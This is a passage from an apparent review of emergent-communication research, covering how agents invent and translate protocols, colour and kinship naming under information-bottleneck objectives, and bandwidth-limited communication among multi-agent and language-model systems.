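| ImageNet photographs | 85.8% | 30.9% | 89.7% | 42.7% |
| COCO photographs | 88.8% | 42.9% | 89.3% | 49.7% |

In VQEL, the speaker invents a language by playing both speaker and listener before it trains with a separate listener. This speaker lost about half its accuracy, somewhat less than the speaker trained with REINFORCE from the start.

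The paper's remedy uses the part of the VQEL speaker that learned to interpret messages during self-play. Before sending a message, the speaker uses this part to check whether it could pick out the target from the message, and adjusts its message generator for up to 300 steps. The listener stays fixed. Letting messages grow to 15 symbols raised the adapting speaker's accuracy on digits by up to 15 points, but did little for speakers that didn't adapt. Overall, adaptation beat the unadapted methods by up to 35 points on digits and by 10 to 15 on shapes.

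In the main version, the adapting speaker sees the distractors and the other speakers don't use them, so the comparison favours adaptation. Another version avoids this by adapting to a stream of unlabelled test images instead of the candidates in the current round. In both versions, the speaker uses its own understanding in place of the listener's, so a message that seems clear to the speaker may still be ambiguous to its partner. Rita's co-adaptation loss is the same kind of gap between speaker and listener.

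### Translation into English

A human listener is a harder test than a new neural network because people won't spend thousands of rounds learning a protocol, so one option is to translate it. Using the ManyNames dataset, Tucker's group fitted a linear map between a trained speaker's codebook vectors and GloVe vectors, which place English words near each other when people use them in similar contexts. A simulated English speaker then named a photograph, the map converted the name's GloVe vector into a vector in the agents' space, and the trained listener used it to choose a photograph.

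Accuracy rose with the informativeness of the agents' protocol until the protocol was as informative as the English names, and then levelled off. A listener that can distinguish ducks from geese cannot use that ability if the speaker only says "bird". For VQ-VIB agents, the distances between photographs in the two vector spaces also matched best when the protocol was about as informative as English, and matched less well beyond that. Extra informativeness continued to help the agents with unfamiliar photographs, so the best setting depends on whether the partner is another agent or a person.

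The linear map needs photographs that have both an English name and an agent's message. Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025) needed no such pairs in *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*. They collected messages about photographs and, separately, English captions, then trained a translation system to convert each language into the other and back. Their agents played discrimination games with nine distractors, chosen in four ways. BLEU measures, from 0 to 100, how much the word sequences in a translation overlap with those in human captions of the photograph.

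| Distractors | Game accuracy | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Random photographs | 80.2% | 6.85 |
| One from each of nine other categories | 78.4% | 9.21 |
| Same broad group, such as animals | 77.4% | 6.08 |
| Same category, such as giraffes | 70.5% | 7.41 |
| Any (untrained agents) | 13.6% | 0.07 |

Game accuracy didn't predict how well a protocol translated. The game with same-category distractors had the lowest accuracy of the four games but the second-best translations. Its speakers also used the smallest share of the available symbols. Levy and colleagues suggest that these speakers relied on low-level features such as angle or background, so similar distractors don't always produce richer messages, even though Guo's results might lead one to expect them to.

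The translations usually captured the main subject but missed finer details, and sometimes added objects that weren't in the photograph. Their BLEU scores were similar to the 5.65 that the method achieved on Chinese captions. But the Chinese dataset was much smaller and captions tend to share stock phrases, so the similar scores don't show that the protocols are as easy to translate as Chinese. A more informative measure is how well a text matches the photograph. On this measure, the best translations scored 0.19, compared with 0.15 for translations of untrained agents' messages and 0.29 for real captions. The best translations therefore closed a little under a third of the gap between the untrained agents and real captions.

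Translations of the protocols also succeeded on different photographs in separate runs of the same game, with almost no correlation between runs. Levy and colleagues conclude that each run produces its own language, although some of the variation could come from the translation systems. Someone who has learned to read one pair's messages may therefore have to learn a new language to read the next pair's.

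### Languages that people and language models share

A person can also be a partner from the start. In *Shaping Shared Languages*, Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025) had people and the language model Llama 3 70B develop languages together. The 27 items varied in shape, colour and number. Each player first learned unsystematic invented words, such as "watopo", for 15 of them. The two players then took turns naming an item for the other to pick from a set that included three distractors, and they could change the words as they went. The model's weights stayed fixed, and it learned from a list of words and meanings in its prompt.

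The 15 pairs of people improved from 52% success in the first round to 80% in the fourth. The 15 mixed pairs, each made up of a person and a model, succeeded about 66% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance, and were still improving when the game ended. Pairs of models coordinated in the first round but didn't improve afterwards. They tended to reuse words, with different words for 62% of the items compared with 84% for people, and their words were longer. On these measures, the mixed pairs' languages were closer to people's than to models'.

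In all three kinds of pair, players with more systematic languages communicated more successfully and named unfamiliar items more consistently. Kouwenhoven and colleagues take the mixed pairs' results as evidence that the model adapted to people more than people adapted to it. They suggest training language models with a reward for communicating successfully with people. Their results are encouraging for that idea but don't test it, because the model received no reward and adapted only through its prompt.

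## Which objective produces word meanings like those of human languages?

Agents that develop words without human data can also serve as models of language evolution. If a training objective leads them to group things roughly as human languages do, a similar pressure may have shaped human languages. Most of the evidence is about colour, because researchers have detailed records of how people name colours and a good measure of how similar two colours look.

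### How human languages divide the colours

The World Color Survey asked speakers of 110 languages from non-industrialised societies to name 330 colour chips, with about 25 speakers per language. In 2018, Zaslavsky and colleagues used these data to test whether colour vocabularies use bits efficiently. They placed the chips in CIELAB, a three-dimensional space in which distance roughly matches how different two colours look to people. They assumed that a speaker's belief about a chip is a Gaussian centred on its position, with a standard deviation of 8 units.

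For each language, complexity was measured as the number of bits the words carry about the speaker's belief, and informativeness as the number of bits they carry about the colour itself. Optimizing the information bottleneck (IB) objective gives the highest informativeness possible at each level of complexity, and the languages came close to this bound.

Gyevnar, Dagan and colleagues (2022) repeated the analysis in *Communicative Efficiency or Iconic Learning* and got the same result. They also made an artificial variant of every language by shifting its words along the hue dimension, so that the categories fell on different colours. The variants were further from the bound than the real languages, so the test depends on where the categories lie. The size of the difference is harder to interpret, because the researchers chose the shift that took each language furthest from the bound.

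Two vocabularies can be equally efficient and still divide the colours differently, so researchers also use the normalized information distance (NID). If *V* and *W* are the words that two naming systems use for the same random item, then

$$\text{NID}\;=\;1-\frac{I(V;W)}{\max\{H(V),\,H(W)\}}$$

The NID between two codes is 0 if an item's word in either code determines its word in the other, and 1 if neither word gives any information about the other. The colour studies use a generalised version for speakers who don't always give an item the same name. With the four items at 0, 1, 10 and 11, the near-item code and the task code have an NID of 1, although each carries one bit. The near-item code and a code with one word per item have an NID of 0.5, although the more detailed code keeps the near-item code's boundary and only adds distinctions. The NID therefore penalises differences in complexity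 as well as in where the boundaries lie.

### Efficient colour words from reward

The best argument for task reward is that agents trained on nothing else have developed efficient colour vocabularies. In *A reinforcement-learning approach to efficient communication* (2020), Kågebäck, Carlsson and colleagues had a speaker name a chip for a listener, who then had to pick it out of all 330. The reward depended on the CIELAB distance *d* between the listener's choice and the right chip:

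$$r\;=\;e^{-0.001\,d^2}$$

A choice 10 units off still earns 0.90, while one 50 units off earns 0.08. The researchers also added noise to the colours the speaker saw. Over 250 runs at ten noise levels, agents generally developed fewer colour words with more noise.

The agents' colour vocabularies lost about as much information as human ones of the same size, but they often divided the colours in different places. Kågebäck and colleagues measured the overlap with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical divisions and about 0 for unrelated ones. Human languages with the same number of colour words averaged 0.45 to 0.72 with each other, but only 0.17 to 0.32 with the agents' systems. An algorithm that clustered similar colour chips matched the human languages better than the agents did at every vocabulary size. The agents' smaller vocabularies also lacked the contrast between light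 and dark that small human vocabularies have.

This experiment shows that efficiency isn't enough for human-like categories, but it can't separate utility from informativeness. The agents played a reconstruction game in which they earned more when the listener recovered the colour more accurately, so the reward already measured a form of informativeness.

Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, used a discrimination game in which the listener chose between the target and one distractor. The speaker had 1,024 words for the 330 colour chips. The researchers varied the minimum distance between target and distractor from the 20th to the 80th percentile of the distances between chips, to represent societies that need finer or coarser distinctions. They analysed only the 60 of 140 runs that reached 95% success.

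These vocabularies were about as close to the bound as human ones. Their complexity ranged from 0.84 to 2.8 bits, within the human range, and tended to be higher when the agents had to distinguish closer colours. The IB theory doesn't explain why people and agents have such simple vocabularies, because a vocabulary with a separate word for every chip is also efficient. The reward doesn't explain it either. With distractors beyond the median distance, the simplest vocabulary that Chaabouni and colleagues found with perfect success used 3.75 bits. The most successful pair of agents used 2.68 bits and was right 98.8% of the time, so it could have earned more reward with a more complex vocabulary.

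The pressure towards simplicity seems to come from the discrete channel, as in the experiments of Kharitonov and colleagues. Training with smoother messages, by raising the Gumbel-Softmax temperature, made the vocabularies more complex and, at the highest temperature, clearly less efficient. REINFORCE, which uses single symbols throughout training, produced the simplest vocabularies, even with the usual bonus for randomness. Chaabouni and colleagues suggest that discreteness may also make human words efficient.

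A discrete channel can explain why vocabularies are simple, but not why each word covers neighbouring colours, because the task code is just as simple as the near-item code. Something else in the game must favour grouping similar colours.

### The objective or the distractors?

Tucker and colleagues got much worse results from reward alone in 2022. In their discrimination game, the distractor was a random chip with no minimum distance from the target, and noise with a standard deviation of 8 units blurred the speaker's view. They compared agents trained only on reward with agents trained on utility, informativeness and complexity. For the second group, they raised the weight on complexity step by step to produce a series of vocabularies. In the table, NID is the average distance from each human language to the nearest agent vocabulary, and efficiency loss measures how far the agents' vocabularies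 are from the IB bound. The last three rows are from the group's 2025 paper.

| Agents | Objective | NID | Efficiency loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQ-VIB (Tucker and colleagues, 2022) | All three terms | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| One-hot (2022) | All three terms | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| VQ-VIB (2022) | Utility only | 0.42 | 0.11 |
| VQ-VIB (Tucker and colleagues, 2025) | All three terms | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| One-hot (2025) | Utility only | 0.42 | 0.06 |
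| VQ-VAE, a version without noise in the speaker (2025) | Utility only | 0.38 | 0.08 |

One-hot speakers trained on all three terms matched human languages as well as VQ-VIB speakers did, so the objective matters more here than the speaker's design. In VQ-VIB's more complex vocabularies, the codebook vectors also formed a circle of hues with black and white in the middle, much like the pattern in people's judgements of how similar colour words are. This isn't very surprising, because the speaker's inputs were CIELAB coordinates, and CIELAB has the same layout.

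The difference between 0.42 and 0.16 probably exaggerates how badly reward-trained agents divide the colours. In the 2022 experiment, these agents all ended up within a narrow range of complexity, while gradually raising the complexity weight produced vocabularies across the whole human range. The three-term agents therefore offered many more candidates for the nearest match. Differences in complexity also raise the NID. If an agent's vocabulary has twice the entropy of a human language, the NID between them can't be below 0.5, even if the agent only adds distinctions within the human categories.

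In the 2025 experiments, Tucker and colleagues varied the complexity of reward-trained agents by giving them codebooks of different sizes. These agents still matched human languages much less closely than the three-term agents did, so a lack of variety probably doesn't fully explain the difference. The efficiency results, which don't depend on finding the nearest match, also favour the three-term objective.

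However, random distractors put reward-trained agents at a disadvantage. Ben Zion and colleagues proved that the best loss agents can achieve with random distractors depends only on how often the speaker uses each word, not on which items share a word. With other distractors, it also matters which items share a word. The table gives the best possible success rates in the four-item game when the speaker sees only the target. A distant distractor comes from the other end of the line, and a similar one is the target's neighbour.

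| Items that share a word | Random distractor | Distant distractor | Similar distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 / 10, 11 (near-item code) | 75% | 100% | 50% |
| 0, 11 / 1, 10 (task code) | 75% | 75% | 100% |
| 0 / 1 / 10 / 11 | 87.5% | 100% | 100% |

When every distractor is far from the target, agents can use one word for neighbouring colours without losing reward, but not for distant ones. The minimum distance in the Chaabouni group's game therefore encourages agents to group similar colours, in the same way as the informativeness term does for Tucker's agents. Runs with a minimum below the 20th percentile didn't converge, so the Chaabouni group's experiments provide no evidence that reward alone works with random distractors.

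Noise is a less likely explanation for the poor results of reward alone. Tucker's group added noise to the speaker's view and Chaabouni's did not, but noise should favour compact categories. This is because noise often makes a speaker send the wrong word near a boundary between two words, and scattered categories have more boundaries.

Tucker and colleagues object that Chaabouni's group obtained a human-like range of vocabularies by hand-crafting the environment. That is true, but Tucker's group obtained its range by adjusting the weight on complexity. Neither method explains why a particular language is as complex as it is. The environmental explanation has the advantage that researchers can check it by studying what people use colour words for. Chaabouni and colleagues cite a finding that the Tsimané, a non-industrialised community, use colour words only to distinguish familiar artificial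 objects.

The best test would be to train agents on reward alone with distant distractors and measure the NID between their vocabularies and human languages. For now, the colour experiments support the view that efficient colour words require some pressure to group similar colours. That pressure can come from the informativeness term, a graded reward or a suitable choice of distractors.

### Learning without communication

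Communication may not be necessary to produce word meanings like those of human languages. Gyevnar and colleagues trained a model of a child learning colour words, with no reward and no listener. The model is a self-organising map, a 13-by-13 grid of cells that each store a colour and its associations with words. When the model receives a colour chip and its name, it adjusts the most similar cell and the cells around it, so neighbouring cells come to represent similar colours.

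Gyevnar and colleagues trained 50 of these learners on each language in the World Color Survey. The learners began with almost no distinctions between words and gradually developed more complex vocabularies, which stayed close to the IB bound throughout. The researchers conclude that learning alone is enough to explain how colour naming evolved, as long as learners generalise from one colour to another the way speakers extend word meanings.

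However, each learner was copying a language that was already efficient. When the model learned artificial languages with compact but inefficient categories, its vocabularies stayed inefficient, so a chain of such learners might pass an inefficient language on. To show that learning creates efficiency, researchers would need to start from an inefficient language and follow it over many generations. Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier simulated generations of learners in 2023 and found that learning and communication together led to efficient, human-like colour words more clearly than either did alone.

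The self-organising map also has a built-in tendency to group similar colours, because each example changes neighbouring cells. It is therefore an alternative to communication as an explanation of colour vocabularies, but it is compatible with the idea that they depend on a pressure towards compact categories.

### English names for photographs

Gualdoni and colleagues tested all three objectives on a much richer set of things to name. They trained 270 pairs of agents to talk about objects in the ManyNames photographs. In each round, both agents saw a target and a distractor from the same photograph, but only the speaker knew which was the target. The researchers chose distractors that looked similar to the targets, so the agents might have to distinguish a baseball batter from another player. After training, they showed the speaker each object without a distractor, recorded the words it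 used, and compared them with the names that English speakers had given the same objects.

The table compares the pairs that matched English best with those trained on a single objective. Each row is an average over three runs.

| Weights (utility, informativeness, complexity) | NID from English | Task success | Difference from English in complexity (bits) | Difference from English in number of words |
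|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.84 | 0.95 | 1.76 | 559 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0.60 | 0.83 | 2.80 | 1,687 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0.99 | 0.58 | 5.21 | 381 |
| (0.005, 0.98, 0.015) | 0.55 | 0.72 | 1.48 | 22 |

The pairs trained only on utility did best at the task, but their words had little in common with English names. Their vocabularies were almost as close to English in complexity as those of the best-matching pairs, so the mismatch must come from how their words divide the objects.

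The choice of distractors probably contributed to the problem. Gualdoni and colleagues expected competing objects from the same photograph to encourage natural categories. But when the two objects are similar, the speaker is rewarded for distinguishing objects of the same kind (as in the last column of the four-item table), while a name like "player" groups them. The speaker also saw both objects during training, so it could use a word to mean something like "the darker one", which would help in the game but have no stable meaning when the speaker sees one object alone. The poor match is good evidence against reward from this game, but weaker evidence against reward in general.

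The best-matching pairs had only a slightly lower NID than the pairs trained purely for informativeness (0.55 against 0.60). The three runs gave very similar scores, so the difference is probably not due to chance, although the researchers selected the weights because they matched English best. The improvement might come entirely from a more English-like level of complexity, rather than from better-placed boundaries.

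A rough calculation supports this, assuming each speaker always uses the same name for a given object. English then carries about 5.2 bits and the informativeness-only vocabulary about 8.0 bits, so the NID between them can't be below 0.35, even if the agents only divide English categories into finer ones. For the best-matching vocabulary, the lower limit is between 0.22 and 0.28, depending on whether it is more or less complex than English. The limits differ by more than the scores do. The complexity term is still useful, since using the right amount of detail is part of speaking like a person. With informativeness alone, the agents used about 2,000 words where English speakers used about 400.

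It's less clear that utility contributes anything. Gualdoni and colleagues don't report a separate score for agents with the same balance of informativeness and complexity but no reward. A similar comparison is possible in the colour experiments, where the theoretically optimal IB vocabularies, which ignore utility, have an average NID of 0.18 from human languages, against 0.16 for agents trained on all three terms. This difference is small compared with the standard deviation of the IB scores (0.10).

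A designer who wanted English-like names would have to accept much lower task success, since the best-matching pairs succeeded only 72% of the time, compared with 95% for pairs trained on utility. This loss probably comes mainly from the pressure to use fewer bits. The weight on informativeness doesn't explain most of it, since some pairs with more than 0.7 of the weight on informativeness and none on complexity succeeded over 90% of the time.

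The agents' lower success might itself be human-like. People can say "the batter on the left", while these agents had to use a single word. Gualdoni and colleagues cite evidence that people limited to single names also fall short of maximum success at this task, but don't compare the agents' 72% with a human score.

The researchers suspect that the agents and people differ mainly on unusual objects. To check, they took the 15 photographs that best represented each of 69 common names, and the NID fell to 0.45. This fits their explanation, but they don't report the same test for the single-objective agents, which might have improved just as much on these easier photographs.

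The comparison also includes only English. Vocabularies in the World Color Survey vary widely in complexity, and other languages might match agents with other weights. The weights that best fit English therefore can't establish how strongly each pressure acts on human language in general.

### Kinship terms

Languages also differ in how they name relatives. English has one word for an aunt, while Vietnamese has several, depending on which parent she is related to and whether she is older or younger than that parent. In *On the Optimality of Kinship Naming* (2025), Le, Lindeman and Alhama applied the trade-off between informativeness and complexity to kinship terms in English, Dutch, Spanish and Vietnamese. They counted phrases such as "my mother" in collections of text to estimate how often speakers of each language refer to each relative.

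Le and colleagues leave perceptual uncertainty out of their version of the theory because people don't mistake one relative for another. The listener's average loss then has the same two parts that Rita and colleagues identified, an information loss and a co-adaptation loss. Le and colleagues call a naming system optimal when the co-adaptation loss is zero. This requires only that the listener, on hearing a word, give the right probability to each relative it could mean. For example, a listener who hears "brother" should give an elder and a younger brother equal probabilities if speakers mention them equally often.

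Any way of grouping relatives under words can pass this test. A language with one word for mothers and younger male cousins and another for everyone else would be optimal if its listeners knew how speakers used the words. Le and colleagues report that neural networks playing a discrimination game with relatives develop systems that are optimal in this sense. This shows that the listeners learned to interpret their speakers' words, not that the words resemble human kinship terms.

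In 2012, Kemp and Regier used a more demanding measure of complexity, the number of logical rules needed to define a language's kinship terms. A mother is an older female parent, for example, while a category of relatives with nothing in common would need a longer definition. By this measure too, human kinship systems lie close to the best available trade-off. The result is better evidence about meaning because the measure favors terms that group relatives who have something in common. But Kemp and Regier assumed that how often people need to mention each relative doesn't vary between languages, an assumption Le's group set out to correct.

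### Word length and message statistics

In human languages, common words tend to be short (Zipf's law of abbreviation). In *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication* (2019), Chaabouni and colleagues found that neural networks trained only to communicate successfully instead gave the longest messages to the most common items, and most messages were close to the maximum length. Longer messages seem to be easier for the listener to tell apart, and training did not penalize the speaker for extra symbols. When the researchers added a penalty on length, common items began to get shorter messages, as in human languages.

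The complexity term in the three-part objective can't replace this penalty, because mutual information doesn't depend on message length. Suppose four items have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and their messages have 1, 2, 3 and 3 symbols. The average message has 1.75 symbols. If the speaker instead uses messages of 3, 3, 2 and 1 symbols, the average rises to 2.63, but both protocols have a complexity of 1.75 bits and are equally informative and successful. A designer who wants human-like word lengths therefore has to reward them separately, whatever the weights on the other three terms.

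In 2025, Boldt and Mortensen searched directly for signalling-game settings that produce human-like messages. They scored each protocol with the XferBench benchmark, which trains a language model on the agents' messages and then measures how well it learns human languages. Message entropy predicted a protocol's score. The search also confirmed that agents tend to keep entropy close to the minimum the task requires. The design of the game may therefore strongly affect how human-like the messages are, even if the agents are always trained on task success.

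This benchmark measures something different from NID. The language model is trained only on the messages, which are sequences of symbols, and not on the objects that the agents were talking about. A protocol could have human-like statistics and still group the objects in ways that no human language does.

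## What a limited channel changes, from small networks to language-model agents

Robots and phone networks have limited bandwidth, so the engineers who design their messages have a practical reason to limit the number of bits. Many use the information bottleneck (IB) to design messages that preserve information about the task, such as the correct action or the reward. In Zaslavsky and colleagues' IB model of colour words, a message should instead preserve information about the state the speaker has in mind.

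In *Toward Goal-Oriented Communication in Multi-Agent Systems*, Charalambous, Pappas and colleagues (2025) call this general approach goal-oriented communication. Like Tung and colleagues, they judge a message by how much it helps the agents achieve their goal. One system in their survey drops redundant commands to a drone, cutting the data sent by over 60% while still controlling the drone effectively.

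### Information about the state or about the task

Let *X* be what the speaker sees, *M* the message, *T* the true state that the speaker's belief is about, and *Y* the task variable. The agents minimise one of these:

$$\text{belief version:}\quad I(X;M)-\beta\,I(M;T)$$

$$\text{task version:}\quad I(X;M)-\beta\,I(M;Y)$$

The table applies both versions to the items at 0, 1, 10 and 11, with *β* = 2. The best value is in bold. In the belief version, the speaker's perception has noise with a standard deviation of 1. In the task version, *Y* is whether the item is outer or inner.

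| Code | Complexity (bits) | Bits about the state | Belief version | Bits about the task | Task version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Near items share a word | 1 | 1.00 | **−1.00** | 0 | 1 |
| Task code | 1 | 0.16 | 0.68 | 1 | **−1** |
| One word each | 2 | 1.16 | −0.32 | 1 | 0 |

The task version selects the task code, as reward does. It ranks the near-item code below silence because that code uses one bit and carries no information about *Y*.

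"Relevant information" in the task version is therefore a proxy for utility. The two match exactly when the listener states probabilities and earns a logarithmic reward, as in the earlier case of recovering the speaker's input. They match less closely under other rewards. For example, a warning needed in one round out of a hundred carries at most 0.08 bits, however much reward is lost by missing it, while a distinction that divides the rounds evenly carries a full bit even if it has little effect on the reward.

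Information about the reward is an odd training target because it disappears once the agents succeed. If the speaker uses the task code but the listener always answers "outer", the word predicts the reward perfectly and so carries 1 bit of information about it. Once the listener learns to use the words, every round earns full reward, so the word carries no information about the reward. Like the extra terms of Eccles and colleagues, this term can help a speaker get started while the listener still ignores the words, but it can't replace reward as the goal.

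*Generalization Bounds of Emergent Communications for Agentic AI Networking* adds both IB terms to the ordinary task loss. The paper's argument for the relevance term is also about learning. The meaning of messages can drift while the agents' behaviour keeps changing, and a fixed task variable gives the messages something stable to refer to.

Work of this kind gives no weight to informativeness as Tucker and colleagues define it. If it succeeds, that is evidence for compressing messages around a task, but not for describing the speaker's input regardless of the task.

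### Agents that pay for their messages

Wang and colleagues applied the IB to multi-agent reinforcement learning in 2020 with IMAC, a method that compressed messages and improved coordination. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Bandwidth-Efficient Multi-Agent Communication through Information Bottleneck and Vector Quantization*, point out that IMAC's continuous messages are hard to limit to an exact number of bits. In their method, an agent sends one of 16 learned vectors, which takes four bits. A trained gate controls whether the agent sends anything at each step, and the relevance term rewards messages that predict the team's reward.

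The task is search and rescue on a 20-by-20 grid with moving obstacles. Four agents, each seeing only a 5-by-5 area, look for three to five targets. The table gives averages over eight training runs.

| Communication | Success | Bits per episode |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8% | 0 |
| Random times | 22.1% | 1,400 |
| Fixed schedule | 26.5% | 850 |
| IB with continuous messages | 28.8% | 2,616 |
| Attention to selected messages | 31.5% | 2,200 |
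| Full observations | 35.2% | 2,800 |
| Farooq and Iqbal's method | 38.8% | 800 |

The method used 71% fewer bits than sharing full observations, with no loss of success. Its lead in success is small, though. When Farooq and Iqbal gave the full-observation agents a network as large as their method's, those agents' success rate rose to 36.1%.

The IB term probably didn't cause the drop in bits. Training also penalized each message, through a small deduction from the reward and a penalty on opening the gate. Without these two penalties, the agents used 2,891 bits and succeeded 35.2% of the time, about the same as agents that shared everything. Each message also counts as four bits even if it carries less information, so the IB term could have simplified the messages without changing the total. At the strictest gate setting, the agents used only about 200 bits, but success fell to 18.9%. All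 of these results come from one simulated task.

*SANEmerg* (Xiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains two agents in a mobile network. The first watches the traffic from a phone app, such as a game or a video call, and signals to the second, which allocates radio capacity. The second agent's reward is highest when the capacity matches what the app needs. Training adds two terms to the task loss. The first term is for learning how important each part of the message is, so that the first agent can drop the least important parts when bandwidth falls, without retraining. The second term penalizes description length, and in practice it is the usual upper bound on $I(X;M)$.

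With both the importance filter and the description-length penalty, accuracy reached about 96% at 250 bits per second. The baseline, whose agents learned their messages with a separate autoencoder, needed nearly 750 bits per second to reach its maximum of about 76%. The filter alone reached its best accuracy sooner than the baseline, but that accuracy was no higher, so the penalty seems to have improved the messages as well as shortening them.

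The baseline had no limit on message size and no pressure to be brief, so this result does not clearly show that task-driven compression is better than reconstruction. The size of the advantage is also unclear. In a separate comparison of training progress, the baseline was only 10% to 12% behind, and the paper's headline figures (28% better performance with 46% less bandwidth) match neither result.

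### Sending what a partner will need next

Fang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Spatial Memory Through Predictive Coding*, choose a target between the speaker's belief and the task. Their speaker should send what best predicts the partner's next observation, given what the partner already knows:

$$-\,I(M;\,O_{\text{next}}\mid S_{\text{partner}})\;+\;\beta\,I(X;M)$$

Here *β* multiplies the complexity penalty, so a higher value means more compression. The first term rewards predicting what the partner will see. This differs from utility, because such predictions don't always help the partner act. It also differs from informativeness about the speaker's input, since details that the partner already knows or won't encounter don't increase it.

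In the experiments, a team of agents searches a three-dimensional maze for a hidden target. The agents build maps from camera images and exchange compressed versions of these maps.

| Bits per step | Predictive messages | Full broadcast |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 73.5% | 67.6% |
| 4 | 64.4% | 28.6% |

Cutting the bandwidth by 97% lowered the predictive agents' success rate by about nine percentage points. Full broadcast is a weak comparison at four bits because it has no mechanism for selecting what to leave out. A bottleneck trained to maximize reward would be a better comparison, and would show whether predicting the partner's view is a good training target.

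The messages affected behaviour. When Fang and colleagues replaced a true message with one the agents had used for a false target, the listener turned towards the false target. Agents also sent many messages from deep inside dead ends, where a short warning can save a partner a long detour.

In *More Interactions Make Communications More Efficient*, Zheng, Deng and colleagues (2026) also avoid sending what the listener already has, but they still train for the task. Both sides store earlier messages, and the objective counts only the task information that a new message adds to those. On streams of images, the speaker sent less information and the listener classified more accurately than with earlier methods.

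### Short protocols that are also quick to find

These penalties limit the information in a message, not the computation needed to produce it, though Xiao and colleagues present theirs as a limit on computation. Telling a listener whether a large number is prime takes a lot of calculation even though the answer is only one bit, whereas sending the number itself takes almost no calculation even though it uses many bits.

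In *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening*, Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues (2026) ask when a protocol can be useful, brief and quick to compute at the same time. Two speakers, Alice and Bob, each make a private observation and take turns sending bits. Charlie, who has no information of his own, reads the exchange and chooses an action, and all three get the same reward. The probability of every pair of observations and the reward for every action are known in advance.

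Suppose that some protocol of *k* bits earns an expected reward of *α*, though nobody knows how to find it. Alice and Bob each have up to *n* possible observations, and Charlie has *m* actions. Bedaywi and colleagues give an algorithm that finds a protocol earning at least *α* − *δ*, in time polynomial in *n*, *m* and 1/*δ*. Up to a constant factor, the number of bits it needs is at most

$$\frac{2^k\min(m,\,2^k)}{\delta^2}$$

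This number doesn't depend on *n*, so the messages stay the same length however many observations are possible.

Trying every short protocol is infeasible even when one bit is enough, because Alice can divide her $n$ observations into two groups in $2^n$ ways. The proof instead replaces the game with a coarser one. The algorithm picks some sets of Alice's observations and some sets of Bob's. In the coarse game, each speaker knows only which of these sets contain its observation, and the reward for an action is the average of its original rewards over all the cases that now look the same.

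The algorithm must pick sets that make the two games nearly indistinguishable. For any group of Alice's observations, any group of Bob's and any action, the contribution to expected reward may differ between the games by at most *ε*. Whenever the algorithm finds a combination that differs by more, it adds those two groups to its sets. With each addition, the coarse game accounts for at least about *ε*² more of the variance in rewards. The total variance is limited, so the process ends within about 1/*ε*² additions.

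A *k*-bit exchange can end in at most $2^k$ ways. Each ending pairs one group of Alice's observations with one group of Bob's and leads to a single action. The unknown good protocol therefore earns at most $2^k\varepsilon$ less in the coarse game than in the original. If Alice and Bob report which sets their observations belong to, Charlie can play the coarse game perfectly, so this reporting protocol earns at least as much there as the unknown one. The reporting protocol earns the same in both games, because the coarse rewards are averages over cases that it treats alike. Setting *ε* to $\delta/2^k$ gives a total loss of at most *δ*. A sharper estimate of the unknown protocol's loss in the coarse game reduces the number of bits when there are few actions.

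Finding short protocols is harder when play must be perfect. Unless P = NP, any polynomial-time algorithm that always finds a perfect protocol must sometimes use at least about $2^k/4$ bits when *k* bits would be enough. The proof uses graph colouring, in which connected points must have different colours. Alice and Bob each receive a point, and Charlie must tell whether they received the same point or two connected ones. With a four-colouring, Alice can send her point's colour in two bits, and Bob can add one bit to report whether his matches. Conversely, any perfect protocol of *ℓ* bits yields a colouring with at most $2^\ell$ colours, so finding short protocols is as hard as finding colourings with few colours.

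Agents that instead exchange their best guesses until they agree can do very badly. Bedaywi and colleagues construct games in which the agents agree from the start on an action that earns at most $2^{-k/2}$, although *k* bits would allow perfect play. If *k* is 6, they earn at most an eighth.

The theorem is more important in theory than in practice. With *k* = 1, two actions and *δ* = 0.1, the expression above comes to 400 bits before any constant factor, while a speaker needs only 30 bits to identify one of a billion possible observations exactly. The algorithm also reads the rewards from a complete table, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to agents that learn by trial and error. The hardness result is still relevant to these agents, because it suggests that noisy rewards aren't the only reason good protocols are hard to find. Finding a perfect short protocol can be intractable even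 for someone who knows the whole game.

### Summaries passed between language models

For agents built on language models, the limit is often how much text a model can take in. Models tend to perform worse as their context fills up, so designers have them pass each other summaries. These agents start with human language, so they don't have to invent a code and have little trouble agreeing on what words mean. The two studies below used existing models without training them to communicate, so they show what happens when agents compress their messages but not which training objective gives the best protocol.

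*An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (He, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) pairs a small "compressor" with a larger "predictor". The compressor reads a long document and a question and writes a summary, and the predictor answers from the summary alone. On questions about medical records, replacing the smallest Qwen-2.5 compressor with the 7-billion-parameter version raised accuracy by 60%, while increasing the predictor from 70 billion to 405 billion parameters raised it by only 12%. A better predictor can't recover what the summary left out, and about two thirds of the compressors' errors were summaries that lacked an answer or necessary details.

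Compression also made writing research reports cheaper. When the predictor, GPT-4o, worked from a 14-billion-parameter model's summaries of the search results, its reports scored 2.3% higher than when it worked from the raw results, at 28% of the cost.

These accuracies and costs are direct measurements. The claim that mutual information explains them is an interpretation. He and colleagues estimate the information in a summary *z* of document *x* by comparing how likely the compressor would be to write it about that document and about the *N* documents in the test:

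$$\log\frac{p(z\mid x)}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{l} p(z\mid x_l)}$$

The average of this quantity can't exceed $\log N$, or 4.3 bits for 20 documents. It measures how well a summary identifies its document, as in a discrimination game with random distractors. A summary that gave little more than the patient's name could score close to the maximum. Several of the larger compressors reached the maximum, where the estimate can't distinguish a good summary from a better one. Another model supplied the probabilities for most estimates, because very small models sometimes assigned high probability to nonsense.

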